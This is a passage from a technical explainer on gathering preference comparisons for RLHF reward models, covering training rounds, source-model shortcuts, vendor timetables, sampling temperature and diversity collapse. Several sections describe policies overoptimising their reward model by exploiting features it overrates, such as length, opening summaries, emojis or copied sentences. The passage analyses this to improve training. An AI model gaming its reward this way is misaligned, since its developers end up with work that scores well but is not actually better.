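Pooling worked best, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Using a fixed-size sample worked slightly better than using only the newest batch. After only one round of training, quality fell sharply and the labeller's average score turned negative once the policy had moved beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth round, the average score was still positive at that distance with all three methods.

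The collapse is informative because the first-round and newest-batch reward models each had 1,000 comparisons, the same base model and the same labeller, with prompts drawn from one set throughout. The difference was the policy that wrote the responses. This is close to the controlled comparison missing from Malik and colleagues' work, although it compares earlier and later versions of one policy rather than two unrelated models, and it measures the trained policy's quality rather than the reward model's accuracy. An optimised policy's responses probably include the tricks that earlier reward models overrated. Once the labeller has marked these down, the next reward model is less likely to reward them.

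The fixed-size sample came mostly from earlier rounds, yet its results were close to the newest batch's and no worse, which suggests that older comparisons remain useful. One likely reason is that the policy restarted each round. Before it becomes highly optimised, it again produces the kinds of responses that earlier batches cover, and the reward model has to score those correctly too.

Much of pooling's lead probably comes from its larger training set. By the fourth round it used four times as many comparisons as the other methods, and Wolf and colleagues point to earlier work in which larger training sets reduced overoptimisation. The experiment didn't include a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses, so it can't show how much a developer gains by spreading a fixed budget over four rounds instead of buying all the labels at the start. It does show that old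 labels are worth keeping, because the developer has already paid for them and reusing them takes only computing time, which grows with the size of the collection.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to use information from earlier rounds without retraining on the old comparisons. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaged their parameters to make a single model. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method clearly beat using only the latest model. With the larger ones, averaging the scores came close to pooling by the fourth round, but it requires running every reward model during policy training.

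For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. By then the gap between the reward model's scores and the labeller's had narrowed, so there was less for another round to correct. But some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round.

The exact numbers may not carry over to large models. The simulation's penalty coefficient was 0.0001, compared with 0.005 to 0.01 for Llama 2, although the two projects' rewards were on different scales. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's 2022 work in which the ratio of new to old probability exceeded e^25, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 25 nats. Wolf and colleagues found the biggest differences at much higher divergences. The simulated labeller also applied the same standard in every round. Human annotators and their instructions change over time, which could make old comparisons less useful than they were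 in the simulation.

### Where the policy starts each round

The usefulness of old comparisons depends partly on which model each round of training starts from. If training restarts from the original model, the policy will again write responses like those in the first batch, so comparisons of them remain useful. If training continues from the last round's policy, such responses soon become rare, and comparisons of them matter less.

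Restarting was the most reliable choice in the simulation. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the labeller stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They also tried starting partway between a round's first and last policies. Results improved steadily from round to round but did not catch up with restarting, and the worst runs did not recover. The new comparisons improved the reward model, but by then the policy's responses had become so uniform that further training had few different responses to learn from.

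Continuing worked better for Dong and colleagues than it did in the simulation. They ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, starting each round from the previous round's model and training with DPO on all the pairs collected so far. They saw no loss of quality compared with restarting, and training took half as long. Their policy was more constrained, because the DPO penalty still measured its distance from the original model, while the simulation penalized only movement from each round's starting point. The two results are compatible if continuing is safe for a policy that hasn't degraded. Restarting takes more computing time, but it prevents one bad round from damaging later policies.

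### Many small rounds or a few large ones

A developer who can afford 60,000 comparisons could collect them in three rounds of 20,000 or thirty rounds of 2,000. Smaller rounds keep the responses closer to the current policy. They also require more retraining, and the first few reward models have less data.

Suppose the real reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem showing that about d rounds, with about d/ε² comparisons in each, are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error ε makes each batch four times larger but doesn't change the number of rounds, which depends on how many separate things there are to learn about the reward. The theorem assumes that one response in each pair comes from a policy chosen to explore what the reward model is unsure about. It also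 gives only an upper limit, and nobody knows the right d for a language model, so developers can't use it to decide how many rounds to plan.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the trade-off directly in *AIPO*, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In each round, the model wrote new instructions and several responses to each. PairRM, a small ready-made model for ranking responses, picked the best and the worst, and the Mistral model trained on these pairs with DPO. The researchers varied the number of rounds and the pairs per round while keeping the total number of pairs the same.

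Using more rounds with fewer pairs in each raised peak performance and made training steadier. Making the rounds smaller still helped only a little more, and it required switching more often between generating responses and training on them. The team settled on 20,000 pairs per round. It published these results as curves without a table, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

The experiment can't fully explain the advantage, because each new round both took responses from a newer model and updated the reference model in the DPO loss, which corresponds to π₀. PairRM stayed the same throughout, so the advantage must have come from the policy's side of the process, not from keeping a reward model accurate. Developers who retrain their reward model every round might gain more or less.

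Shen and colleagues also found that the policy's responses kept getting longer, and that this problem was more severe with several rounds than with one. They warn that it can eventually stop further rounds from helping, and they devised a new training loss to counter it. If the labeller slightly favours length, each round trains the policy to write even longer responses, much as the OpenAI labellers in 2019 kept rewarding copied sentences.

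PairRM could label thousands of pairs as soon as the policy had written them. When people do the labeling, a round must last at least as long as their work takes, and testing adds more time. Nie and colleagues released eight versions of the character chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and tested each on users for a week. They monitored how far each version moved rather than fixing the schedule in advance. After version 12 failed, they aimed for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version. The next three versions stayed below the 65% warning level, and engagement rose again.

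A limit of this kind suits the purpose of rounds better than a fixed number of weeks, because comparisons go out of date as the policy changes from the one whose responses the annotators saw. Comparisons may still be usable after two weeks of light tuning but out of date after a few days of aggressive reinforcement learning.

### The vendor's timetable

Most developers buy human comparisons from specialist companies, and the contract often determines the schedule. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, when the developer checks the batches, clarifies the instructions and expects to discard a larger share of the comparisons for poor quality than in later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

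A six-week contract with weekly deliveries leaves little time for rounds. Suppose that retraining and checking both the reward model and the policy takes two weeks. Annotators label the original policy's responses in week 1, and a new policy trained on those labels is ready at the end of week 3. The batches from weeks 2 and 3 therefore also compare the original policy's responses. Annotators label the new policy's responses in weeks 4 to 6. Even if the developer starts retraining as soon as the week 4 batch arrives, the next policy is ready only as the contract ends. The six batches therefore cover only two source models, and the batches most likely to have quality problems come from the first.

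Teams often cannot wait for a better policy, because vendors plan their annotators' work weeks or months ahead. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, buyers have to book a slot weeks in advance. According to Lambert, a team new to buying preference data may find that the first batches fail to improve its model, but the deliveries continue, so it spends the last weeks collecting comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in.

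In conversations with several turns, the source models also have to run while the annotators work, because each new pair of replies depends on what the annotator has just chosen and written. The developer must host the models on a server (an endpoint) and make them fast enough for live conversation. With single prompts, it could generate all the responses beforehand. Replacing the source model in the middle of a contract means setting up and checking a new endpoint without interrupting the work.

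Comparisons can also go out of date after delivery. If a team's training code can't use the new data right away, weeks may pass before the team can tell the vendor what to change, and by then the policy may have changed. Lambert warns that such data often goes stale and is wasted, and he thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model. A team can avoid some of this waste by running the whole loop on cheap simulated labels before the contract starts, so that the process already works when the first human batch arrives.

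## Which models write the candidates

For each batch of comparisons, a team must choose which models write the responses. Labels on the current policy's responses are the most relevant, because the reward model will soon have to score more like them. Other sources add coverage by supplying better answers than the policy can write yet and mistakes it may pick up later. Most arrangements give up some relevance for coverage. Mixing sources also creates a risk that the reward model may learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of how good it is.

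### The current policy and its close variants

The simplest method is to sample both responses from one recent checkpoint. OpenAI did this late in its project to train models to summarise Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The two largest groups of comparisons added for the final reward model, with 4,256 and 4,037 pairs, each came from a single policy trained with PPO.

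When the policy writes both responses, every label concerns text that it produces, and no model's habits can become a sign of the better answer. But the two responses often share faults. If a policy always says the sea makes the sky blue, both answers will contain the error and no label will count against it.

For Llama 2, Meta took the two responses in each pair from different variants of the model, which modestly improves coverage. One variant may get right what the other gets wrong, and both still write much like the policy in training. Meta kept this rule for Llama 3, where the two models could differ in their training data and methods, so that one might be stronger at programming, for example. But the stronger model will then win most of the programming pairs, so its habits of style will correlate with the "chosen" label on that subject.

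### Human writers, baselines and earlier policies

For most of their project, Stiennon and colleagues mixed their sources much more widely. They sampled summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines, and added the summaries that the Reddit users had written of their own posts. Adding up the published counts for the final reward model gives three kinds of pair:

| Sources of the two summaries | Comparisons | Share |
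|---|---|---|
| A person and a model | 28,242 | 44% |
| The same policy twice | 26,831 | 41% |
| Two different policies | 9,636 | 15% |

Most batches included some comparisons between the human summaries and the supervised baseline's summaries, which gave the team a fixed point of reference. A change over time in each side's share of wins would have suggested that the labellers' standards were changing, but the shares stayed roughly constant.

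The human summaries are less relevant as training examples, since no policy writes quite like a Reddit user. They may also have misled the reward model. In the final evaluations, a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters won only 43% of comparisons with the human summaries, while a model a tenth of that size won 61% after training on human feedback. The human summaries would therefore have tended to be better than a supervised model's but worse than a well-trained policy's. Including both kinds of opponent probably helped keep the reward model from learning to always favor or always penalize signs of human authorship.

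Some of the other summaries came from best-of-N sampling, with an earlier reward model choosing among the supervised model's summaries. This produces more optimised text without any training. How far it moves from the supervised model, measured by KL divergence, has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The result is 1.2 nats with N = 8 and only 5.2 with N = 512, while the project's PPO policies moved as far as 19 nats. Best-of-N sampling would need about half a billion summaries per post to go that far, so it can give annotators examples of what a lightly trained policy might write, but not a heavily trained one.

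Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for choosing the sources and used what seemed best at the time. They think a simpler approach would probably have worked as well. Their results show that a reward model trained on such a mixture can be good enough to produce summaries people prefer, but they don't show which sources mattered.

### Pools of models and rewritten responses

For Meta's character chatbot project, Nie and colleagues produced alternative replies for annotators to rank by either sampling from a predefined pool of policies or having a model rewrite replies, using step-by-step prompts that experts had designed. Rewriting can produce replies that the current policy rarely writes, such as ones that avoid a known fault. However, rewritten replies are less typical of the policy, and the rewriting prompt may leave traces that a reward model can detect.

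Malik and colleagues found evidence of such traces while building the factual questions in RewardBench 2. They obtained some wrong answers by instructing models to insert subtle errors, and others by collecting the models' natural mistakes. The questions were hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes, which suggests that reward models are good at spotting deliberately inserted errors. A reward model trained mainly on such errors might therefore look more capable than it is.

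UltraFeedback (2023), one of the most widely used public datasets, uses outside models to get a wide range of responses. For each of about 64,000 prompts, it collected responses from four of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. GPT-4 then rated the responses. According to Lambert, the usual way to turn the ratings into pairs is to match the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. ActiveUltraFeedback, a later project, uses 30 models.

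Such a pool covers many levels of ability and many styles, and any developer can reuse the resulting dataset. But the policy being trained may have written none of the responses, and the pairing rule means the strongest models supply a large share of the chosen ones. The preference data for Tulu 3, the open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, include responses from both a wide pool of models and the Tulu model that was about to be trained. GPT-4o labelled the data, which contain about 270,000 pairs.

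A large pool of models may offer less variety than its size suggests. Work on Community Alignment, a dataset of human comparisons, found that responses from different models can vary a good deal on the surface while expressing similar social and cultural outlooks. The dataset therefore uses responses from only one model, sampled in a way that increased the range of positions they took.

### When the source gives away the answer

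Suppose a team compares a large model with a small one on 100 prompts. The large model opens every answer with a one-line summary and the small one never does. People prefer the large model's answer 80 times. Suppose the reward model can also detect factual errors, though not perfectly, and finds fewer errors in the preferred answer in 75% of the pairs each model wins. The 100 pairs then divide as follows.

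| | Large model seems to make fewer errors | Small model seems to make fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the large model's answer | 60 | 20 |
| People prefer the small model's answer | 5 | 15 |

The Bradley-Terry reward model that best fits these labels adds log(80/20), or 1.39, to the score of an answer that opens with a summary, and log(75/25), or 1.10, to the score of the answer that seems to have fewer errors. In the 35 pairs where the small model seems more accurate, the large model's answer still scores 0.29 higher. Detecting errors therefore never changes the reward model's choice. It picks the large model every time and is right in 80 cases out of 100.

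This becomes a problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy can gain 1.39 in reward just by adding a summary to the top of an answer, which is more than it gains by making fewer errors. A real neural network might do worse than this ideal fit, because a summary at the top is much easier to recognise than a factual error, so the network may learn to reward the summary and little else.

Balancing the sources removes the shortcut. The team can keep all 20 pairs that the small model won and a random 20 of the 80 that the large model won. In 15 of the 20 pairs from each group, the preferred answer still seems to have fewer errors. The bonus for an opening summary is now log(20/20), which is zero, and the bonus for fewer errors remains 1.10. Keeping all 100 pairs and giving each of the small model's wins four times the weight produces the same result.

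The balanced reward model is right on only 75 of the original 100 pairs, so it would look worse than the first reward model on a test set with the same imbalance. It is still better for training a policy, because the policy can no longer raise its score just by copying the large model's opening line.

Adding pairs in which one model wrote both answers would not change the bonus for opening with a summary, which would stay at 1.39, the value learned from the mixed pairs. In the added pairs, either both answers open with a summary or neither does, so the bonus cancels out of the loss. Same-source pairs therefore prevent the shortcut only if a team uses no other pairs.

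Balancing can also hide a real preference, such as readers liking an opening summary. To detect that preference, the team would need to compare answers that differ in whether they open with a summary but are otherwise as similar as possible. Lambert describes a related technique for instructions that a program can check, such as starting every sentence with the letter G. One model answers the prompt twice, with and without the instruction, and the answer written with the instruction becomes the chosen one.

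Choosing models of similar strength prevents the imbalance before any labels are bought, which is cheaper than correcting it afterward. This is a good reason to use two variants of the current model, although Touvron and colleagues cited only diversity. Pairing a strong model with a weak one makes the labels clearer, but they then correlate more closely with which model wrote each response.

### Reward models trained on 21 sources and on one

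Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in two public sets of human comparisons, using 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. In PRISM, people saw up to four responses to their first message, drawn from 21 models. The winning model then wrote both responses in every later turn. In Community Alignment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote all four responses to each message.

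They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, each time leaving out a different group of users, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and new to the other five. For each pair they calculated

memorisation = average p when the pair was in the training data − average p when it was not,

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. A high value means that the reward model gets the pair right only after seeing the answer. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these figures from features of the responses, including length, politeness and which model wrote them, and measured how much each feature contributed.

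In PRISM, the identity of the source models was among the strongest predictors. The reward models favoured the same source models that people tended to favour. When a popular model lost a comparison, reward models not trained on that pair did much worse than usual on it, while those trained on it did only moderately worse. The reward models seem to have learned to favour the popular models' style in general and memorised the exceptions, like the small model's 20 wins in the example above.

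About a third of PRISM's pairs came from later turns, where the same model wrote both responses. Consistent with the arithmetic in the example, these pairs did not prevent the shortcut.

Because a single model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, reward models trained on it could not use model identity as a shortcut, but they relied on other shortcuts. One was connected with how the dataset's creators recruited people. The reward models were much less accurate on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models relied too heavily on response length when judging unfamiliar pairs.

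This is the best recent evidence for the source shortcut, but it is not a controlled test. The two datasets differ in their users, prompts and labelling methods as well as in the number of source models. The researchers found associations but did not vary the sources to test their effect. Their reward models had only one billion parameters and trained for three times as long as necessary, which encourages memorisation. A smaller run on PRISM with three-billion-parameter models gave much the same ranking of features.

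Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Tulu preference data rated Tulu models' responses more highly than those trained on the Skywork data did, so the training data can make a reward model favour responses from particular models. But their factual test questions were not clearly harder or easier when the four answers came from different models rather than from one. Reward models' results on the two versions were closely correlated, at above 0.85. If recognising the source always determined the scores, the two versions should have ranked reward models quite differently. Recognising the source probably matters less where it is a poor guide to which answer is right.

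### Repairing a mixture that already exists

Nie and colleagues dealt with the problem one feature at a time. They filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward either one in place of quality. They also tracked how often habits such as the phrase "I feel like" appeared in chosen and rejected replies, and updated the list of habits as the chatbot changed. This works for features that somebody has thought to measure, but a model's style consists of many small habits, and removing the obvious ones may leave enough for a reward model to detect it.

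The team also collected new comparisons to correct its reward model's bias towards English replies, which it favoured even when the user had written in Hindi, and built new fine-tuning data from the chatbot's failures. On a set of difficult test cases, the share of replies in the wrong language dropped from 75% to 1.5%. The figures do not show how much of this drop came from the new comparisons and how much from the fine-tuning data.

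*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more automatic method. During training, it alters the responses in ways that preserve their meaning and gives less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs where the reward model's preference weakens or reverses. In the example above, deleting the opening summary would reverse the reward model's preference in the 35 pairs where the small model seems more accurate. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness, and the method can be used without knowing which model wrote each response. However, those 35 pairs include 15 of the small model's 20 wins, which are the labels that contradict the shortcut, so reducing their weight could also weaken the correction.

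### The case for outside data

A team can still use comparisons of other models' responses. Touvron and colleagues had only public datasets when the Llama 2 project began, and they trained their first reward models on these while collecting their own comparisons. The public datasets contained about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta eventually collected. Roughly three quarters of them came from two collections of online forum posts, in which people had written both answers in each comparison.

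Touvron and colleagues kept the public data even after they had their own, because they had seen no harm from it. They hoped it would make the reward model generalise better and be harder for the policy to exploit. This is reasonable, because a policy that finds a weakness in its reward model starts to write text unlike anything in the recent batches, and a broad collection of outside responses is more likely to contain a similar, labelled example. But they published no comparison with and without the public data.

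Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and public comparisons. It trained the safety reward model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's comparisons on harmful requests, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10%. That 10% was especially useful on pairs in which both responses were safe, presumably because safety comparisons provide little information about what else makes one safe answer better than another.

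The accuracy figures show that relevant training data helps. On Meta's own helpfulness pairs, Meta's reward model scored 63.2%, while two public reward models trained on other data scored 52.8% and 53.8%, barely above chance. The public models were much smaller, which accounts for some of the difference. Meta's model also scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80.0% on Stanford's forum data, so learning about Llama 2-Chat evidently did not stop it from learning about other sources.

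Experiments by Malik and colleagues partly supply the comparison that Llama 2 lacked. For all five of the smaller models they started from, training a reward model on the Tulu and Skywork data together gave a higher RewardBench 2 score than training on either alone. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, for example, the scores were 63.7 with Tulu data, 64.5 with Skywork data and 73.3 with both. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since using only part of either set lowered the scores.

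The gain disappeared after PPO. Of the nine well-matched reward models built on Tulu, three had trained on 80,000 outside pairs as well as Tulu data, and their policies scored about the same as those of the six trained on Tulu data alone. Reward models trained only on the outside pairs produced weaker policies, although Malik and colleagues attribute this to the different prompts rather than the source of the responses. Outside comparisons therefore look safe to add to data that includes the policy's own responses, but riskier to use in its place.

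A team that mixes sources can check for the shortcut before training by counting how often the names of the two source models alone predict the label. In the example with the large and small models, the names alone give 80%, so 80% accuracy from a reward model is no evidence that it judges quality. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which the team leaves some source models out of the training data and measures accuracy on their responses.

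## Temperature and the variety of sampled responses

Two responses from the same model to the same prompt usually differ because the model samples each token. The sampling settings control how much they differ. A team wants the responses to differ enough for a label to be informative, but still resemble what the policy will write in training and in use.

### How temperature works

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. At temperature T, it picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T):

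pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A low temperature magnifies the differences between token scores, so the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token. A high temperature shrinks those differences, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often. The table shows the probabilities for a choice between three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Chance that two draws match |
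|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities. If a response involved ten such choices, two samples would match on all ten about 7% of the time at T = 0.5 and 0.1% of the time at T = 1. Long responses therefore rarely match word for word, though they may still say the same thing.

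### Too little difference and too much

Near-duplicates teach a reward model very little. Each training step on a pair moves the reward model's parameters in proportion to

(1 − p) × [∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)],

where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice and ∇r is the direction in parameter space that raises a response's score fastest. If the two responses are identical, the bracket is zero and the label has no effect. If one answer about the blue sky says "kids" where the other says "children", the bracket is small and concerns only that word. The annotator still has to pick one, so the label is close to a coin toss and costs as much as any other.

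Very high temperatures also add nonsense to the responses. Suppose one sensible token has a score of 20 and 50,000 nonsensical ones each have a score of 0. At T = 1, the model picks a nonsensical token about once in 10,000 tokens. At T = 1.5, it does so about once in 13, so a 200-token answer contains around 15 of them. Annotators will reject such answers, and the reward model will learn to penalise errors that the deployed model almost never makes.

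*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found that below a certain temperature, which varied between models, repeated samples were largely identical and could not form preference pairs. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, lowering the temperature towards about 0.9 improved the model trained on the pairs, because the rejected responses became closer in quality to the chosen ones. Below that level, the chosen and rejected responses became indistinguishable and the trained model got worse.

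*InCo-DPO* (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off with the larger Gemma 2 9B. Gemma wrote five responses to each prompt, continuing from a few tokens supplied by a stronger model. A reward model picked the best and worst, and Gemma trained on these pairs with DPO. The "consistency" column shows how typical the responses are of the policy. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

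| Temperature | Consistency with the policy | Reward gap within pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

As the temperature rose, the pairs became more distinct and less typical of the policy, while the average reward hardly changed. The peak at 0.7 fits the theory, but the win rates differ by less than two points on 805 prompts, so its exact position could be due to chance.

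### Settings at Meta and Google DeepMind

For Llama 2, Meta varied both the temperature and the model variant between the two responses in a pair. This adds variety, but it works best if neither variant is always sampled at the higher temperature. Otherwise the variant sampled at the higher temperature will make more mistakes and lose more often, and the reward model may learn to penalise its style.

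Touvron and colleagues also studied which temperature produces the best answer when the model gets many attempts. They sampled up to 100 answers per prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest reward-model score. For the model trained on human feedback, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they took 10 to 100 samples. The best temperature changed during training, so they advise readjusting it with each new version of the model.

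The temperature needed to produce a given variety of responses may change as a model is trained. Suppose training multiplies all of a model's token scores by 1.25, which makes it more confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. Sampling at T = 1.25 then restores the exact probabilities the model had at T = 1 before training. Real training also changes the ranking, so a higher temperature can only partly undo its effect.

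The range of 1.2 to 1.3 applies when the team draws dozens of samples and keeps only the best, and is not a recommendation for preference pairs. A few bad answers do no harm in that setting, but an annotator comparing two random samples will often see them. The reward model also did the scoring, and it may overrate some of the stranger answers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) likewise found that higher temperatures helped both early and late in training, but it studied reinforcement learning on reasoning, where the model again learns from many attempts.

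Top-k sampling limits nonsense more directly by letting the model choose only among the k most likely tokens. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a simulated labeller. To collect labels, they sampled from the five most likely tokens so that the responses would differ enough for a choice between them to be informative. For evaluation, they always took the most likely token, which gives the same answer every time.

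In the example with 50,000 nonsensical tokens, k = 5 would exclude all but four of them. It would also exclude good options wherever more than five words fit, such as at the start of a story. All four training methods that Asghari and colleagues compared used k = 5 to collect labels, so their results don't show whether another value would work better.

### More samples and different instructions

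Drawing more samples per prompt increases the chance of finding a rare kind of response. If the policy takes a particular approach 5% of the time, two samples include it in about 10% of cases, four in 19% and sixteen in 56%. Asghari and colleagues drew sixteen and sent two to the labeller; choosing the most informative two is a separate problem. Generating extra responses takes only computing time and adds variety without making any single response less typical of the policy. It works poorly for approaches that the policy almost never takes.

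A team can instead ask the model for different responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, labelling them can't reveal the first group's preference.

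In one study, researchers sampled four responses at a time to everyday prompts from each of 21 models. At a temperature of 1, on average only 15% of sets included at least one response that favoured traditional values. The researchers also tried temperatures of 0 and 0.5 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed. They then asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", which makes each response less likely to repeat the others. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%.

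To see whether this affected training, Zhang and colleagues had a simulated labeller choose the responses that better matched a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and trained two Llama models on its choices. The fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time when the responses were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, but about 70–90% of the time when the responses were written together.

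The prompts and the labeller were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that a model cannot learn a preference from labels if the candidates don't differ in the relevant way. It is weaker evidence about response quality in general, because the instruction was to vary values and the test measured values. Responses written to such an instruction are also less typical of the policy's usual output. In Community Alignment, the first message of each conversation has three responses written together and one ordinary response, which keeps some of the comparisons close to the model's normal behaviour.

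*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) varies the plan for a response while limiting randomness in the wording. The model first writes a short plan at a higher temperature, then writes the response at a lower one. For the sky question, one plan might be to describe a prism and another to compare light with bouncing balls. In one test, this method gave higher rewards than using a single temperature for both steps when diversity was equal, by more than 25% at some diversity levels. On another benchmark, using separate temperatures made no difference.

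### Differences that mislead the reward model

Some kinds of variety make the labels worse. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may favour longer or more confident answers, or ones with more emojis, even when the information is no better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models often rely on features such as length and list formatting more than people do, and linked this to imbalances between chosen and rejected responses in the training data.

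A small imbalance in how often chosen and rejected responses use lists can bias a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on a filtered version of UltraFeedback preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. When the researchers added pairs in which only the chosen response contained a list, that figure rose to 77.5%, even though the added pairs made up just 0.7% of the data.

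This is why Meta filters its character chatbot's pairs by length and emoji count. The filter prevents the labels from teaching the reward model to favour emojis, but it also prevents them from correcting a bias the model already had from earlier training. That may be why *From Lists to Emojis* found that removing every example with a given pattern did not fully remove the bias. Balancing the pairs, so that the reply with more emojis loses as often as it wins, could correct the bias.

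Besides tracking such features in the preference data, Nie and colleagues compare the answers that rejection sampling keeps with those it discards. They also measure the features in the model's output after each stage of training, which can reveal problems that don't appear in the preference data.

One such problem came from the prompts. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation and amplifying it, so they began cleaning the training prompts as well. A program that removed repeated phrases and fixed formatting in the fine-tuning data and prompts reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations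 by 60%. Filtering pairs can protect the reward model, but it doesn't prevent the policy from picking up habits from other sources.

### When training makes the policy repeat itself

Preference training tends to make a model's responses less varied, so later rounds of collection have fewer distinct responses to compare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to the goal of maximising average reward. A policy that mixes several responses can't have a higher average reward than one that always produces the best of them, so training favours a single response even when others are nearly as good. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy counteracts this, but often not enough.

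*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses the case of two possible responses. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B equally often and 60% of people prefer A. The ideal policy under the penalty then writes them in the ratio

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the top of the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so the policy writes A 98% of the time. Training therefore reduces the share of sampled pairs that contrast A with B from half to 3%, or about 670 pairs in a batch of 20,000.

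Raising the temperature recovers little of the lost variety. If the choice between A and B depends on a single token, a temperature of 1.25 raises the share of contrasting pairs from 3% to 7%. Restoring a 60/40 split would take a temperature of 10, which would turn the rest of the response into gibberish. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues likewise found in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) that a higher temperature often fails to widen a model's range of responses unless its training encouraged a wide range.

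Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from every training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 mean the same and 16 if they are unrelated. This number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models. The wording stayed at least as varied, so the finished models expressed the same content in many different ways.

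Preference training caused only part of the loss of diversity. In the version of Olmo that answers directly, fine-tuning on example answers removed 38% of the base model's diversity of meaning, and DPO removed another 23%. In the version trained to reason first, the figures were 62% and 4%, probably because its example answers came from just two models, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models produce more varied answers than the data they are meant to match, so narrowing is not inevitable.

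Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. The researchers did not study how the narrowing affects preference collection, but it probably wastes the most labels on tasks like IFEval, where several good answers exist and the policy has stopped producing most of them.

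A team can check for near-duplicate responses before paying annotators by sampling a few responses to each prompt and comparing them. It has to compare their meaning, because a search for repeated phrases would miss responses that say the same thing in different words. *CommunityBench* (2026) applies this kind of filter when assembling sets of Reddit comments. It converts each comment to a vector and rejects any whose similarity to another in the set is 0.8 or more. Model responses to one prompt resemble one another more than Reddit comments do, so they would probably need a different threshold.

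Raising the temperature varies responses more for some prompts than for others. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. After training on human feedback, Llama 2-Chat still gave varied responses to requests such as writing a poem, but it gave nearly the same answer each time to a factual question, even at high temperatures. If that answer is right, the team can label responses to other prompts instead, but if it is wrong, sampling more responses may not help. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking the model's single most likely answer. For such questions, the correct answer may have to come from another model or a person.

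## How far apart in quality the two responses should be

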